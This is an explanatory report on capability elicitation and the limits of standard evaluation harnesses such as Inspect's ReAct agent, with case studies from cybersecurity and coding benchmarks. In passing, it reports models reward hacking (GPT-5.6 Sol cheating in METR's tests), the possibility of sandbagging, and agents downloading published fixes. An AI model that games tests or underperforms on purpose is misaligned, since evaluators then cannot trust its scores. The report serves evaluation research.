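# Capability elicitation skill and the limits of standard evaluation harnesses

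## What is capability elicitation, and what does a standard harness do?

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show its full ability on a task. A language model that gets a bare question and one chance to answer often does worse than the same model would if someone built a setup that gave it clearer instructions, a command line to try things out on, and room to correct its mistakes.

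The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before their release. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual elicitation techniques: prompting the model to plan or to split a task into parts, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and keeping the best one, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. An older AISI essay, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also includes fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, and ways around the safeguards that make a model refuse.

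In a capture-the-flag task, an evaluator places a model in an isolated Linux machine, where it has to find a secret string called the flag. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. It needs a *scaffold*, the program around the model that supplies the prompt and tools, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The *harness* is the larger software that runs the evaluation. It contains the tasks and a scaffold to use if the evaluator doesn't choose another, and it starts the runs, enforces limits, keeps logs and scores the answers. (Papers on "harness optimization" usually use "harness" to mean the scaffold.) A *default* is any setting that the harness applies unless the evaluator changes it, such as one submission per task.

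The *token budget* is the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the model may read and write before the harness stops the run. A model that prints a few enormous files to the screen can use up its budget before looking in the right folder. That run then gets the same score as any other failure. An evaluator could see what went wrong by reading the *transcript*, the full record of what the model wrote and did in that run.

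If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on forty tasks and reports the best result on those same forty, that result is partly luck. Evaluators therefore tune the setup on a *dev set* and measure the result on a separate *test set*. AISI keeps the two apart because elicitation on the test tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. A test can also understate what a model can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. If a run records 40% and better tools would have brought 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, but evaluators only learn the second figure if someone does the extra elicitation.

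### One evaluation from start to finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page of estimates, describes how METR carries out an evaluation run. METR is a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since published a newer round of METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,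 but the web page is still useful because it shows which parts of the procedure involve people.

People do nearly all of the work in the first stage. They arrange access to the new model and try to understand how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they debug unfamiliar behaviour in its API. If it is open, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, since many of METR's tasks are private.

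Elicitation on a small dev set comes next, and this too is a matter of human decisions. Staff choose a scaffold, which may be a simple research agent or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex, and adjust it to remove *spurious failures*. These are failures that a small, general fix would remove and that tell an evaluator little about the model's ability. In guidelines for this work, METR (2024) gave the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the end of the task instructions. (Telling such failures from real ones is a skill in itself.)

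The software then launches six independent runs of every test-set task, about 1,000 in all, and stops each one at a limit on tokens and time. This should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and people have to restart runs.

The last stage combines automated and human work. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to get the score without doing the task. Staff flag further runs by hand, and several human reviewers decide how to score them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. Software can count the tokens, but it is harder to tell whether more would have helped, because that depends on what the model was doing when the run stopped. An analysis program then computes the result. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, though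 the thousand runs themselves need only a day in theory.

Human decisions can greatly change an evaluation's result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours with the cheating runs scored as failures, over 270 hours with them scored as successes, and 71 hours with them excluded (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Scoring is different from elicitation, but the two are hard to separate fully here because METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. For the same evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a written guide to setting up its Codex scaffold, so at least some of the knowledge of how to get good work out of a model can evidently be written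 down and shared.

METR's 2024 guidelines involve more human labour than this. Evaluators read every test-set run that fell short of the best score and write down why it failed. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR admitted that the work was labour-intensive but hoped that a small team experienced in such evaluations could do it within a month. It called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet used them for a full evaluation. A novice can sign the declaration in good faith just because they don't know of an easy improvement that an expert would have tried first.

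### What ReAct and Inspect supply

The simplest scaffold in common use is the ReAct loop. The name is short for "reasoning and acting", and IBM's *What is a ReAct agent?* traces it to a 2023 paper by Yao and others. In the capture-the-flag task, the model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

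Many evaluators run this loop inside Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that produces the answers (a ReAct agent, for instance) and a scorer. Inspect also provides isolated machines for agents to work in, a transcript viewer and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A newcomer can start one of these evaluations with a single command, which is what makes it possible to hand evaluations to junior staff.

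The table shows how Inspect's ReAct agent behaves with its default settings, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* page. In the table, "context window" means the most text a model can take in at once.

| Situation | Default behaviour |
|---|---|
| General instructions | A short prompt asks for the best possible answer and for some reasoning before each action |
| Instructions for the particular task | None; the evaluator writes them |
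| Tools | Only a tool for submitting an answer; the evaluator adds a command line or anything else |
| The model submits a wrong answer | The run ends, with no second attempt |
| The model stops using tools without submitting | A message tells it to proceed or to submit |
| A content filter blocks the model's reply | No retry |
| The conversation fills the context window | The run ends and the log gives the reason |

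The message sent to a model that has stopped using tools is a good example of elicitation skill built into software. Models sometimes announce that they are about to use a tool and then don't, and in a cruder scaffold the run would end in failure. Somebody noticed this and wrote a fix, so every user of the agent now benefits from it without needing to know about the problem.

The evaluator still has to do other parts of the job. In its 2024 guidelines, METR set three minimum requirements for any scaffold: room for step-by-step reasoning, a command line, and some way to manage tasks that outgrow the context window. By default, Inspect's agent meets only the first. The framework includes a command-line tool and several methods for shortening long conversations, which can meet the other two, but someone has to turn them on. An evaluator is unlikely to forget the command line in a hacking task,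 but could much more easily overlook the context setting.

Ready-made evaluations close some of these gaps but also make their own choices. The capture-the-flag example in Inspect's tutorial gives the agent a command line, Python and three attempts, and stops each run after 30 messages. Such a cap is based on a guess about how long a model can keep working usefully, and it stays in the code when the models change. The UK AI Security Institute says that caps on turns, tokens, time or money keep tests affordable and comparable, on the assumption that a larger budget would make little difference. It now doubts that assumption for recent models on cybersecurity tasks.

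Even so, ReAct is not a weak choice. AISI's documentation calls it the baseline for judging more complex agents and says it can be "surprisingly difficult" to hand-tune an agent that does better across a diverse set of tasks. The page cites no experiment to support this, but the developers who wrote it have presumably tried. The remark also doesn't address how much tuning could improve performance on one particular kind of task, which is often what an evaluator cares about.

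METR (2026) moved its time-horizon work from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria; o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but could not say why Vivaria's suited them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was higher in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, and on METR's enlarged set of tasks the three models it tried scored nearly the same in both systems. The harness therefore has some effect, though a modest one in this case. But an experienced team ran both harnesses, so the comparison does not show what happens when an inexperienced team runs either.

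### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score on a task depends on the setup, which covers the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget. The model's full ability on the task is the highest score it could reach with any setup that someone could realistically build. A test tries one or a few setups and reports the best score. Chance aside, that score cannot exceed the model's full ability, and it may be well below it. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different setup.

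Nobody can try every setup, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation in a given test was optimal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation used.

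The bound holds for genuine successes, but reward hacking or test answers in the training data can push a score above the model's real ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This also widens the gap between score and ability, but a more skilful evaluator may not be able to close it because the cause lies in the model.

"Could realistically build" also depends on who is building. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only the abilities people can draw out of the model. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found. METR's guidelines take a middle course, aiming for the ability that others could reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model.

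Evaluation scores matter because developers have published frameworks that tie stronger safeguards, or a decision to hold a model back, to thresholds of dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews these frameworks and quotes one that requires "concerted efforts at capability elicitation", scaled to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers wanted more detail on those resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm in cyberspace. That argument fails if the elicitation was poor, so the template calls for documentation of the process and independent review of the transcripts.

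Evaluators routinely judge that a model cannot yet do something. In its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but stressed its uncertainty. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. For that conclusion it relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, because it considered its own time-horizon figures too uncertain.

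An underestimate is also harder to notice than an overestimate, because people recheck a surprisingly high score but tend to stop investigating after a low one. AISI's tiers of testing show how this can happen. *Early lessons* describes a first tier of light, automated tests, which take a few days and give low confidence that they have reached the model's most advanced abilities. If the results are concerning or surprising, testers move to a second tier, where they elicit abilities by hand for that particular model. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but if the automated tests miss an ability, testers have no reason to do the manual work that might have found it.

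AISI lists as an open question how far results from a lower tier can substitute for results from a higher one. Any team that grows by giving new staff a standard harness faces the same uncertainty, because it is unclear how much of an experienced person's work the software can take over. The harness already launches the runs, enforces the limits, keeps the records and does most of the scoring, and it can apply any remedy that someone has written into it. It is doubtful whether it can also supply the judgement needed to choose a scaffold for an unfamiliar model, suspect that a failure is spurious, see that a budget was too small and know when to stop looking.

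To estimate how much of an expert's elicitation skill a harness's defaults lack, a newcomer and an experienced elicitor can test the same model with the same harness and test set. The newcomer uses the defaults, while the expert first tunes the setup on a dev set. Both have the same token budget for each run, because otherwise the difference between their scores could also reflect the expert's extra spending. A large difference would be fairly easy to interpret, but a difference near zero could mean either that the defaults are good or that the expert failed to find what they lack.

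## How much can expert effort raise a measured score?

Most published evidence on the size of the elicitation gap comes from a rougher comparison, in which one team reports a low score and a later team gets a much higher one from the same model or a similar one. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite two examples from cybersecurity. On Meta's tests of software exploitation, scores rose from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. On the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF, scores rose from about 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. The later teams did get these higher scores, but the original papers show that the summaries mix results from different models and, in one case, omit a change to the test itself.

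### Meta's exploitation tests and Project Naptime

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the model saw a C program that sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for its input. An input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, and the model had to work out the exact length that would overwrite a particular number there. It got half marks for overrunning the buffer and full marks for hitting the right value. Most models scored zero and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5%. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

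Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, argued that the tests were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the input string, so it could not reason or try anything out first. They gave the same tests to models in a scaffold called Naptime, which provides a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of whether an attempt has worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They had been developing Naptime since mid-2023, mainly for their own research and not for this benchmark.

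GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% when rerun with Meta's prompt, but in Naptime it scored 71% on a single attempt and 100% on ten. The 100% is a *pass@k* score, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, with k equal to ten. Extra attempts don't explain the rise, because twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, all of it from half marks. Nor do memorised answers, which Meta ruled out by generating the test programs at random. This is among the clearest published demonstrations of an elicitation gap.

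The rise from 24% to 76% is much harder to attribute to Naptime alone. In these "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model has to find an input that crashes a program. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached the 76%, had scored 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% must belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand had also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes programs crash reliably when they misuse memory. That alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 16% to 32% with Meta's own prompt. They also found that some programs had a far easier way to crash than Meta had intended. With that shortcut removed and AddressSanitizer on in both cases, Naptime still helped, but mostly when the model could try many times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 26% with the old prompt and 32% in Naptime on one attempt, and 32% and 55% on twenty attempts.

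The gain also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited on buffer overflows, perhaps because it could not handle so many tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash at first reached only 26% on twenty attempts. Meta's prompt had never told the model that it needed to exploit a vulnerability, and Glazunov and Brand, though specialists with a year of work behind them, had kept that omission in Naptime's first version. After reading the model's transcripts, they added one sentence to the prompt to fix this, and the score rose to 72%.

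### InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (2023) introduced 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a public practice site at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in early tests, and Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 out of 81. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, then reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), using techniques they described as well known.

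Petrov and Volkov's summary attributes both the 40% and the 92% to GPT-4o, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. It also covered all 100 tasks, whereas Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. With the original style of agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks on one attempt and 43 on ten. After tuning, it solved 79 (92%) on five attempts. (The 95% needed a second model, o1-preview, to write the plans.) Each attempt after tuning could be three times as long, so the total allowance rose from 100 turns per task to 150. That 50% increase seems unlikely to explain the rise from 43 tasks to 79.

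The original agent could take ten actions per task and saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. In the logs, Turtayev and colleagues found that the agent often had the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They gave the agent its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each result, installed the software packages it had been trying to use, and made it write commands in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably. They also added a ReAct loop, a planning step and more turns.

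To see which changes mattered, they started from the best version, which solved 81 tasks, and undid one change at a time. The agent solved 73 tasks without the fixed format, 77 with ten turns instead of thirty, 78 without the extra packages, and 78 without the plan. The skill is hard to reduce to a single rule because the fixes evidently overlap. An evaluator who missed one of them would have lost little, but missing them all would have lost almost half the benchmark.

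Five weeks is the only figure for effort here, and working time may not predict scores well. At a hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov held in March 2025, one entrant spent 17 hours designing an agent and another team spent about 500. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, though scores so close to the maximum could hide a real difference.

### Low and high elicitation on SWE-bench

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared their own deliberately simple scaffold with the best one on a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software for a model to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in their scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The best public entry known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

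Top entries of this kind usually use more computation on each task, for instance by generating several solutions and choosing among them. They also use prompts written for this benchmark, with separate instructions for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of the 29-point gap therefore comes from extra computation rather than skill, and nobody has measured how much.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 at both levels of elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with the simple setup and 87% with stronger elicitation. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%. They thought the gap on Cybench was narrower because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on it. If they were right, a small known gap on a benchmark is weak evidence that the simple setup is good enough.

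The table includes only comparisons in which both scores belong to the same model.

| Source | Tasks | Model | First setup | Later setup | Known effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand | Buffer overflow, ten attempts | GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 100% | About a year on the whole framework |
| Glazunov and Brand | Memory corruption with the shortcut removed, twenty attempts | GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 55% | The same |
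| Turtayev and colleagues | InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 50% on ten attempts | 92% on five attempts | Five weeks |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% | Unknown |

### Five scaffolds on one model

Another way to look for unused ability is to run one model in several good scaffolds and count the problems that at least one of them solves. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReCreate* with five leading open-source agents, all running GPT-4o on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 and the weakest 102. Together the agents solved 184 different problems, including 52 that all five solved. Hao and colleagues treat the 37 of those 184 that the best agent missed as problems the model could have solved with a better scaffold.

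Running five scaffolds also means making five attempts at each problem, which can raise the combined score by luck alone. Suppose the best agent always solves 120 of the problems and has an even chance of solving each of another 54. A typical run then solves 147. Over five runs, the agent has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing any given even-chance problem every time, so the runs together would solve about 172. In this example, luck would account for 25 of the 37 extra problems without any change of scaffold. The true share is unknown because the comparison has no repeated runs of a single agent.

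The variation between repeated runs is probably not small. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. Running the same agent again changed the outcome on a median of 13% of problems, the same median as switching to a different agent program. The problems that only one program solved in the first round were different from those that only it solved in the next.

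The figure of 184 is still somewhat relevant to a safety evaluator, because an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked can keep trying. But the spread between 102 and 147, a difference of 15 percentage points, is better evidence of the effect of scaffold design, since those agents were all among the best available.

### Converting gains into training compute

A gain of ten points on one benchmark may be a much larger improvement than ten points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore expresses gains as the extra training that would have had the same effect. If a model is trained with an amount of computation C and then improved, for example with a better prompt, C′ is the estimated computation that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score. The *compute-equivalent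 gain* is C′ divided by C.

One example uses Google's PaLM models and a set of school mathematics problems. The 62-billion-parameter model, when prompted with worked examples to reason step by step, outscored the 540-billion-parameter model without such a prompt. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. The prompt therefore improved the score by at least as much as increasing training computation by a factor of 540/62, or about 9.

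Often no such pair of models exists, so Davidson and colleagues assumed instead that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On another mathematics test, 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of choosing among candidate answers raised it by 8. The better method was therefore equivalent to 8/20 of that compute increase on a logarithmic scale, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

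Most of the techniques in their survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. By these estimates, a careless evaluator could in effect be testing a model with a fifth of the training. But the estimates are rough. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, which inflates the 9, and the same kind of prompt produced smaller gains in newer models. The ratio also becomes very large wherever extra training barely helps, and one estimate was 1.2 million. The ratio is of little use for agents, because a bare model without tools can't do most agent tasks, whatever its size.

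### Spreads on 2026 models

Results for newer models are mixed. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tested ten models in each of five agent harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4, for Qwen3.6 Plus (53.6% to 69.0%). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points on general assistant tasks. But Liu and Han, who tested seven models including Claude Opus 5.5 on two sets of tasks, could mostly rule out differences of more than 5 points on the larger set. They found a few exceptions of 8 to 14 points on one set or the other.

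In all three studies, the researchers swapped one scaffold for another and did not have an expert tune a setup for each model. The results show how much the choice of scaffold changes a score, and an experienced elicitor might raise it further. Some of the spread in scores is also noise, since the best of five scores will exceed the worst even if the harnesses are equally good.

Liu and Han cite a result closer to a newcomer's situation. Zheng and others (2026) found that a harness scored 19.1% on a benchmark when connected through a minimal adapter, and 73.4% when connected through a complete one. A junior evaluator who did only the minimum to get the software running could easily publish the lower number.

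### Why published rescues overstate the usual gap

A team that spends five weeks on a benchmark and gains two points has little reason to publish. Teams presumably also choose benchmarks on which the first score looks suspiciously low. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own survey, because inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The published cases therefore show that expert effort can raise a score by a large amount, but evaluators can't use them to estimate how often it will.

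The first setups were also weak by current standards. Meta's prompt forbade any reasoning, and InterCode's agent saw only a small part of its own history. Inspect's ready-made hacking evaluations now include much of what Turtayev and colleagues added by hand in 2024, so a newcomer who uses the defaults should fall short of an expert's score by less than the old figures suggest.

Leaked answers are a further problem for InterCode-CTF, whose tasks come from a public website. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when their agent got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. They asked it to guess flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may just have been easy. They suspect that OpenAI's training data included part of the benchmark. Memorisation alone can't explain why GPT-4o did so much better after tuning, because the model would have memorised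 the same material in both setups. But it could have widened the gap if the new setup gave the model more chances to use what it remembered.

New tools can leak answers too. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and they discarded those runs. An evaluator who saw the score jump after adding a web browser might well have credited good elicitation. Worked examples in a prompt can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a report that one of the agents supplied with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, includes examples that overlap with the test tasks.

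Finally, tuning on the test tasks inflates the later score. Turtayev and colleagues describe no separate dev set, and they seem to have read the logs, made their changes and measured the result on the same 85 tasks. A longer history would probably help on any hacking task, but a package installed because the model tried to use it on one of these tasks might be useless elsewhere. Hao and colleagues kept tuning and test tasks separate when they had an AI agent tune scaffolds, and their average score across 13 sets of tasks was 66%, compared with 60% for the best human-designed method. That six-point gain is much smaller than the forty-point one, but the tasks and models differ too much to use it as a correction.

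The later score is also only a lower bound, which creates an error in the opposite direction. Glazunov and Brand did not try to optimise Naptime for Meta's benchmark. When they doubled the number of steps on the original memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on twenty attempts rose from 60% to 76%, so their published setup had left some of that model's ability unmeasured.

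## What does a skilled elicitor do with a failed run?

The sentence that Glazunov and Brand added to Naptime's prompt was easy to write, but working out from the transcripts that the prompt needed it was harder. An elicitor takes much the same steps with any failed run. They read the transcript, find where the run went wrong, decide whether the model or the setup caused the failure, choose a fix, and check that it also helps on other tasks.

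UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from the institute's safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals and faulty tools as well as the models' own mistakes. No one can read that much text closely, so an elicitor has to know where to look. METR's 2024 guidelines give some clues. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the agent may sometimes crash, or the instructions may have two reasonable readings.

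The error message at the end of a transcript may come long after the mistake that caused it. An agent that misreads a file name early on can work for another fifty steps before anything breaks. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorted 1,593 failures of AI agents, collected from research papers and developers' discussions of software faults on GitHub. It recorded the stage where each defect entered, if the evidence showed it, rather than the stage where the final symptom appeared. AI reviewers also seem to do better when they look for the mistake one step at a time. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), the same model located errors several times as accurately this way as when it judged a whole transcript at once, though the researchers were testing their own method.

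### Telling the model's faults from the setup's

The same symptom can have several causes. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The model may have invented an argument that the tool doesn't accept, the request may have been fine but the outside service down, or the service may have sent back a garbled reply that the agent didn't check. An elicitor who sees only "tool call failed" can't tell which problem to fix.

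Of the 1,196 failures from GitHub, Li and colleagues attributed 618 to the agent, 568 to outside conditions, and 10 to a mixture. Developers use GitHub to report things that break, so outside conditions probably cause a smaller share of failures in a well-kept harness. The "agent" in these counts also includes software for planning and memory, which an elicitor would treat as part of the setup. The counts are still a good reason not to assume that a failed run reflects a weak model.

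An elicitor can help separate the causes of a failure by running the same task with different combinations of model and scaffold. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes eight such pairings that each attempted the same 100 research tasks, with some models running in several scaffolds and some scaffolds running several models. If a model makes a mistake in Claude Code but not in Codex, an elicitor would first suspect the scaffold. If the model makes the mistake in every scaffold, the weakness is probably in the model, unless the task itself is broken, in which case every pairing fails. This method takes a lot of computation, as the paper's 800 runs averaged 92 steps each.

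An elicitor usually has to settle for changing one thing and running the failed task again. A success on the second try proves little, because results can vary between runs even when nothing has changed, as Liu and Han found with coding agents. So the elicitor has to rerun the task several times, with and without the fix, and then test the fix on tasks that weren't used to develop it.

Many sensible-looking fixes fail that last check. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of written guidance, either on mathematics or on general procedure, and average accuracy rose in only 2 of 16 comparisons. In another experiment, they removed tool descriptions from the prompt. Accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark in the scaffold OpenCode, but fell in three of the four in ZeroClaw. An elicitor who applied the lesson from OpenCode to ZeroClaw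 would have made most of the ZeroClaw results worse.

### METR's three categories

In its 2024 guidelines, METR tried to turn this kind of judgement into written rules by sorting failures into three categories.

*Spurious failures* have a small fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, a model might refuse on ethical grounds, claim it can't use the internet when it can, or wait for human approval that will never come. Bugs count too, such as a scoring program that marks a correct answer wrong.

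*Real failures* have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or be unable to use something it read much earlier in the run. METR also counts a failure as real when a better scaffold would help but would take a lot of work to build, so some real failures are part of the elicitation gap.

*Tradeoffs* are failures that an elicitor could easily fix for the task at hand, but the fix might do harm elsewhere. A model that writes very short summaries of its progress may leave out a detail it needs later, but if told to write longer ones, it may run out of context on another task. METR also counts a browsing tool that can't read one website as a tradeoff, since special code for that site would help with nothing else.

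The category decides what the evaluator may do about the failure.

| Category | On the dev set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Make an honest attempt to fix the main types | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Fix the main types without fitting the agent too closely to these tasks, or decide to patch them | Leave it as a failure, unless the team has decided to patch this type |

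The team can stop working on the dev set once no spurious failures remain and it has dealt with every major type of failure. It can also stop if it has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing.

METR lists some signs that a failure is spurious and caused by a model's habits. One is that the failure occurs several times, mostly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that a prompt can correct, whereas one that errs in both directions has poor judgement. Another sign is that an attentive person without special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct the mistake. If that is right, a careful newcomer could find many spurious failures, though noticing a mistake in one transcript is easier than knowing which small change will prevent it in all of them.

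METR presented all this as reasoned guesses and had not "experimentally confirmed that the different types of failures mentioned are natural clusters". Its later evaluations don't test the categories either, but they show what happens when people apply similar ideas to a new model.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a model that was good at programming but bad at acting on its own. The simple scaffold that had worked for most leading models was not enough, so METR switched to one called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rates each command twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. Triframe improved the results significantly, but the model still sometimes repeated a failing action a great many times, or invented the output of a command that had printed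 nothing.

METR suspected that the developer had not trained the model to work as an agent. METR lists this kind of repetition as a spurious failure, and its guidelines recommend at least some fine-tuning. But METR did only basic elicitation on this model, less than on others, and the score didn't improve because no one did the missing training. METR speculates in one part of the report that basic training for agency could significantly increase the model's abilities as an agent, and in another that more elicitation would not significantly change the results. Perhaps it meant that the model would improve, but not enough to change METR's judgment of how dangerous it was.

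### What a missed diagnosis costs

Suppose a model solves a share *p* of the tasks at first, and a small fix would turn a share *f* of its failures into successes. If the evaluator recognises a share *r* of those fixable failures, and every fix works, the reported score is

*p* + *r* × *f* × (1 − *p*).

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines an AI agent that writes code for evaluating other agents. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its code failed in 14 of 40 cases. Nine of those failures had the same cause. The code used DeepEval, a software library that by default runs its measurements asynchronously, without waiting for each one to finish. This requires an extra function, which the model had not written. When the researchers turned off asynchronous mode by hand, the code worked in all nine cases.

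An evaluator who recognises all nine would report 0.65 + 9/14 × 0.35 = 0.875. One who recognises only three would report 0.65 + 3/14 × 0.35 = 0.725, 15 percentage points lower for the same model on the same tasks.

Hardly anyone would find exactly a third of these failures. Once an evaluator understands one, the other eight are easy to spot, so the likely scores are 65% if they miss the cause and 87.5% if they find it. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed only once more, in 15 of 40 cases, but for a mixture of reasons. Six failures came from misusing Python, five from faulty arithmetic with timestamps, and others from import and syntax errors. An evaluator who diagnosed one of these failures would still have to diagnose most of the others. How much poor diagnosis lowers a score therefore depends on how many failures share a cause, as well as on how many there are.

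Whether Sonnet's nine failures are spurious is also debatable. They recur in the same way, and one setting fixes them all. But METR wants a spurious failure to have a fix that works on nearly any task, and a hint about DeepEval helps only on tasks that use DeepEval. The agent also had access to up-to-date documentation, so a strict reader could argue that it had what it needed and still got the code wrong, and could defensibly report 65%.

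### Two failures that are hard to classify

Suppose a model in a hacking task tries one exploit, which fails. It has four fifths of its token budget left, but it submits a report that the system appears secure.

METR's lists contain this behaviour twice. "Giving up" with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach is a tradeoff. One reader may think of a fix that would suit any task, such as telling the model how much budget remains and asking it to continue. Another may worry that this would make the model waste its budget on hopeless ideas in other tasks, which METR also lists as a tradeoff. A third may think the model stopped because it had run out of ideas, and call the failure real.

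All three readings fit the transcript, so to choose between them an evaluator has to add the message and rerun several dev tasks. If the model tries new exploits and some of them work, it had been stopping too soon out of habit. If it keeps repeating the first exploit with small changes, the third reader was probably right.

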